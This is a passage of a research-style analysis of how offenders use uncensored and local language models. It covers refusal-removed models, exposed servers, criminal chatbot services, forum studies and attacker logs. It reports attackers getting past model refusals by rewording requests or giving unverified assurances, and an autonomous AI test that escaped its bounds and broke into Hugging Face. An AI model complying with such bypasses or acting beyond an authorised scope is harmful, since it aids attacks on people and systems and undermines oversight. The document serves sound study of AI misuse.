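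They then tested a random sample of 84 of these, and none had safeguards. With a sample that size, about 3.5% of the full list, or some 400 models, could still have them. The bigger problem is that "uncensored" also covers models that were never modified. The most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release that never had safeguards to remove. The total also includes compressed copies and mixtures of other models, so it overstates how many distinct models an offender could choose from.

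Counts that rely on publishers' own labels are lower. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Michigan Public, which carried the same public-radio report as WYSU, counted only models altered by one recent method and found over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. It attributes the growth to the alteration becoming much easier. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model repositories in an earlier search of Hugging Face.

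The security company ThreatDown also tracked uploads and downloads of models with such labels. New uploads rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026, and the roughly 6,000 such models on the site were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days, about seven times the monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b. These figures don't show how many people use the models, because one user may try twenty of them and an automated system may download the same one every time it starts.

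Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not necessarily fit that description. In early October the site took down a modified model whose publisher had explicitly marketed it for cyberattacks, but according to Stokel-Walker it left similarly marketed models online and did not explain why it treated them differently. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone is different. The difference probably matters to a novice. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, replied that removing them only makes a model answer questions and does not imply a criminal purpose.

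Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that people were using the models. They searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. These applications used 98 of the 11,598 models available for download, fewer than 1%. They found another 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of which offered unrestricted chat. Three underground forums contained only 32 listings related to uncensored models, and these concerned erotic role-play as well as malicious code and hacking.

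Those 32 listings are weak evidence of widespread criminal use, though a person who downloads a model and runs it privately would not appear in any of these places. In some of these places, experienced members taught newcomers how to build a cheap substitute for a paid criminal chatbot, which reduces the skill a newcomer needs.

### Private servers left open to the internet

Some people who run models on their own machines leave them open to strangers by mistake. A program that serves a local model normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but its owner can make it reachable from the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day survey, run with the internet-scanning company Censys, that found one popular program of this kind on 175,108 machines in 130 countries.

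Most of the machines were not permanent services. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size, and 72% of the model versions used 4-bit compression. A model of that size and compression is roughly what fits on a home computer, although large cloud companies owned about a third of the machines.

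SentinelLABS found 201 machines with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, about 0.1% of the total. It calls this a minimum because it could read only the instructions that machines exposed. The figure also leaves out machines with a modified model, which needs no such instructions.

An offender could use somebody else's exposed machine for free, while the owner paid for the electricity. SentinelLABS considers this especially attractive for spam and phishing. Its survey recorded which models the machines offered and what they could do, but not how often offenders used the machines. It also does not count local users in general, because a scan cannot detect a machine with the normal restriction. The total of 175,108 would therefore leave out an offender who took basic precautions.

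### Criminal AI services in 2023

The easiest way for a novice to use an uncensored model has been to pay someone else to run it. *Malla* (2024) examined 212 criminal services built on language models and identified eight models behind them. Some operators misused hosted models from companies such as OpenAI. Others offered an uncensored open model through a website, so customers got a chatbot without installing anything.

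*AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* summarises tests in which the programs that these services wrote performed poorly. Of 22 programs aimed at VICIdial, a call-centre system, none altered its databases or disclosed its data. Of 39 aimed at a website with deliberate flaws for teaching, 7 attacked it successfully, but none exploited the flaw that the researchers had asked for. Both totals count only programs that compiled, meaning that a computer could convert them into a form it could run, so the success rate per request was lower.

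The study dates from 2023, and models have improved so much since then that its tests do not indicate how well a similar service would do today. Its account of the business is less dated. The supposed developers of one well-known service later told a forum that they had only offered an unrestricted chatbot built on a free model with 6 billion weights, and that anyone could get the same results without paying them.

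### Three years of forum discussions

That admission appears in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the fullest study so far of how ordinary cybercriminals have taken up AI. The three researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for AI-related words. They limited the search to threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025, and found 97,895 threads.

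Two of the researchers read about 3,200 of these threads, and one of them also went through more than 20,000 other discussions. They chose 300 of the 3,200 at random and 300 from across the range of topics. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b selected the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. The researchers ran it locally to keep the data under their control. About 80% of its selections were relevant, but it almost always failed to identify what a thread was about. Hughes and colleagues warn that its selection alone would have been misleading, because it favoured long discussions of coding and missed much more common uses of AI.

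Forum members were very interested in chatbots marketed for crime, but they mostly wanted free access or speculated about the chatbots' future. Many reviewers did not find the chatbots particularly useful. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn hacking or to build a working tool. Interest declined from early 2024 as members turned to getting around the refusals of mainstream models.

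AI saved time for people who could already program. They used it instead of searching for error messages and consulting reference sheets, and the successes members described were usually in their legal jobs or hobbies. Several members said a user has to know enough about code to notice which part is broken. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new software flaw or to make malware meaningfully better. Sellers advertised a few simple products as AI-written, but nobody offered serious malware that included a language model.

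The gains were in work fraudsters had already automated. Members used language models to fill websites with articles that earn advertising money, to make social-media bots seem more human, and to hold more conversations at once in romance scams. This still took a lot of manual work and often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. When everyone could produce more, each article or conversation earned less. Some romance scammers complained of losing victims to companionship chatbots.

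Hughes and colleagues explain this by saying that writing code was never much of an obstacle. Ready-made scripts and tools are sold in these communities, or shared free once they have become less effective, and beginners can use them without understanding them. A chatbot therefore competes with programs that already work, just as it competes with the ready-made malware that offenders can rent or copy. Beginners also learn from one another, and value the company and status as much as the knowledge. A chatbot can explain an error message but cannot offer membership of a group, and several members said they did not want to talk to one on a forum.

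This explanation fits fraud and common malware well. It is less useful for crimes that have no ready-made tools for a beginner to copy.

The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January 2026, members adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming on a large scale, much as legitimate companies did. They still used it mainly for generic code, and many newcomers complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Others finished a program but found no way to make money from it.

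### What offenders' prompt logs contain

The logs that Cisco's Talos research group recovered from attackers' computers are more direct evidence than forum posts, which contain what people choose to tell others. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Skill made a large difference. Biasini reports that novices could assemble malware that technically worked, but that it did little and they could hardly repair or improve it. Skilled users built far more elaborate systems, including one group's software that ran entire break-ins without human involvement over several months, mainly against victims in Southeast Asia.

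Many of the people in the logs were between novice and expert, and knew one part of the job well. An experienced bulk emailer with little programming ability had AI build a platform for sending to tens of millions of addresses. The platform never signed its messages correctly, Gmail began to restrict them, and the AI spent much of its time fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. A French-speaking operator with modest programming skills did better, turning published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The system collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on its target list, or about 0.6%, but 54 break-ins are still a serious result for someone who could not have discovered the flaw.

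Refusals gave little protection, because most offenders got what they wanted without sophisticated techniques, across every model and platform that Talos examined. The models refused some requests, but inconsistently. One refused to attack a live website and to build a page for stealing passwords, but helped the same person with other attacks after being given an assurance without evidence. Another objected to an operator's plans to overwhelm websites with traffic after it had already helped write the tools.

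Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a June 2026 case, investigated by the security firm OALABS, in which a hacker with questionable skills broke into at least 14 companies. The hacker gave vague requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which supplied most of the technical work. The two models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each flag by rewording the request. The case shows that a weak hacker with a hosted model can get beyond a half-working program, but it doesn't show how many similar people tried and failed.

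Providers see many more cases, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company compared their behaviour with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to ITPro, the least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now performs tasks that once required an expert.

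The gap may look small partly because Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a beginner who tried two things and gave up would have left little to classify. Counting techniques also does not measure how well anyone carried them out. A novice who used 16 techniques badly would score close to an expert who used 20 well, even though the expert did far more harm.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

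The forum and log studies both found that existing skill largely determines what a person gets from AI. Trials with novices suggest something similar, since people with a model made partial progress more often than they completed an attack. A beginner whose model-written tool is limited and hard to maintain also has good reason to go back to a ready-made one, which is roughly what Hughes and colleagues observed.

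Hughes and colleagues call refusals useful because forum members complained that ways around them were increasingly hard to find and often stopped working within a week, but Biasini found that offenders got past them easily. The dates of the studies explain little of this disagreement, since Hughes and colleagues still thought refusals were fairly effective in the first half of 2026, just before Talos published Biasini's findings.

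The way the samples were gathered explains more of the difference. People who have no trouble with a model do not need to ask a forum for help, so forum posts overrepresent refusals. The logs have the opposite bias, because someone who gave up after two refusals would have left a short record and no malicious project for Talos to study. The requests probably differed as well. Many forum members wanted a method that would make a model answer anything, whereas the people in the logs often asked for work that a legitimate security tester might also request. A provider cannot refuse all such work without losing legitimate testers as customers.

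The two studies also use different standards. A refusal that delays an offender by an hour has failed if the standard is whether the offender eventually got the program, but it has partly succeeded if the standard is how many people try, or how many scams one person can run in a week.

How well novices do is harder to determine because agents improved so quickly in 2026. Most of the forum threads date from when people copied code out of a chatbot, while many of the logs record agents that ran commands on a computer themselves. The additional forum sample extends to July, but only 575 of its threads were read, so it could easily have missed a few novices who had recently begun to succeed.

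### What silence about local models proves

Offenders used hosted models in nearly all these cases, but this is weak evidence that few of them run models locally, because most of it was collected in ways that would rarely reveal local use. Talos collected records from programs mainly used with hosted models, and Anthropic and OpenAI can report only on their own customers. Investigators usually need access to an offender's computer to learn about local use.

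As an invented example, suppose 1,000 offenders use hosted models and 1,000 use local ones, and investigators discover 5% of the hosted users but only 0.5% of the local ones. They would find 50 hosted users and 5 local ones, so about 91% of published cases would involve hosted models even though half of the offenders used local ones.

Forums are a better place to look, because members can discuss local models as freely as hosted ones. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, some members became interested in offline models because these never change, so a way around their refusals keeps working. But members generally considered these models weaker and slower, and the models needed better hardware. Sundriyal and colleagues' study of Dread also gives no sign of a large community of local users, since only 0.3% of posts and comments mentioned AI at all.

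Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling the results. Members who demonstrated a reliable method would gain money and status, and these communities have long turned useful tricks into products. Members also talked openly about AI where it did help, as in spam and romance scams, so their silence about malware is more informative than it would be in a secretive community.

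The argument is weaker for people who do not sell their methods. The researchers studied forums that anyone can join, and acknowledge that they can learn little there about invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations or people who communicate privately. An organised gang with a good local system would have good reason to keep it secret, and a novice who succeeds once at home may see no point in announcing it.

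A decline in discussion is also ambiguous. Hughes and colleagues think that members talked less about automated article-writing over time because it had become routine, but they attribute a decline in talk of criminal chatbots to disappointment. The posts support both explanations, since members reported successes with articles and complained about the chatbots. The number of threads alone would not have been enough to tell the two causes apart.

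What offenders spend money on is stronger evidence than what they don't mention. Forum members trade actively in accounts for hosted chatbots and regularly complain about reaching their usage limits. Axios reports that some people in the Talos logs were apparently using AI accounts stolen from companies. Fewer people would pay for or steal access to a hosted model if a free one at home worked as well. This suggests that many offenders still preferred hosted models in mid-2026, though the same person could use both.

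Police could improve on this evidence by recording whether the computers they seize contain language models. The files take up several gigabytes and are easy to find. Investigators would still have to establish what the owner used the model for, because hobbyists may have the same files, and many offenders presumably also run models as a hobby.

### Whether stricter hosted models would push offenders to local ones

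Offenders have little need for a local model if a hosted one usually complies with their requests. The main drawback of a hosted model is that the provider keeps records, which many offenders evidently worry too little about. The hacker in the OALABS investigation even edited a résumé on a machine used for attacks.

If providers made their models refuse more requests, offenders could switch to models that never refuse. Talos documented a Spanish-speaking offender who spent a long time trying to get a model to look for weaknesses in other people's applications, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The refusals delayed the attacks but didn't prevent them, and in at least one case the offender's AI agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

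Legitimate users have moved to open-weight models for the same reason. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by an autonomous AI system, which turned out to come from an authorised test that had got out of control. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the safeguards of commercial models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the records of the attack, so it used the Chinese open-weight model instead. Fortune (2026) also covered the episode, in which the intruder carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch models during an emergency, whereas a novice might need more than a month to do the same.

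Uren argues that the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally. That is plausible for routine attacks, but nobody has shown it by repeating them with Qwen. Uren concludes that very strict safeguards on hosted models would achieve little and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure.

Whether that is right depends largely on how many offenders would switch. Suppose 1,000 people use a hosted model for a crime and 10% succeed, which makes 100 crimes. The provider then blocks all of them:

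| What the offenders do next | People | Share who succeed | Crimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give up | 400 | 0% | 0 |
| Return to ready-made tools | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Switch to a local model | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 39 |

In this invented case, stricter safeguards prevent 61 crimes even though local models are nearly as good as the hosted one. If all 1,000 people switched, there would be 80 crimes and the safeguards would prevent only 20. The provider would also lose the chance to notice any of these people, ban their accounts or pass evidence to the police. None of the studies measured how many people switch after a refusal. Complaints on forums suggest that many instead keep looking for ways around hosted models' refusals, but that may change as local models get better and modified ones become easier to install.

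A novice can avoid the large providers' refusals without running a model at home. The web applications that Lin and colleagues found offer uncensored models through a browser, so users need no special hardware or technical skill. One application reportedly had over 14,000 active users. But the operator of such a service could keep logs, and investigators who seized its servers could read them.
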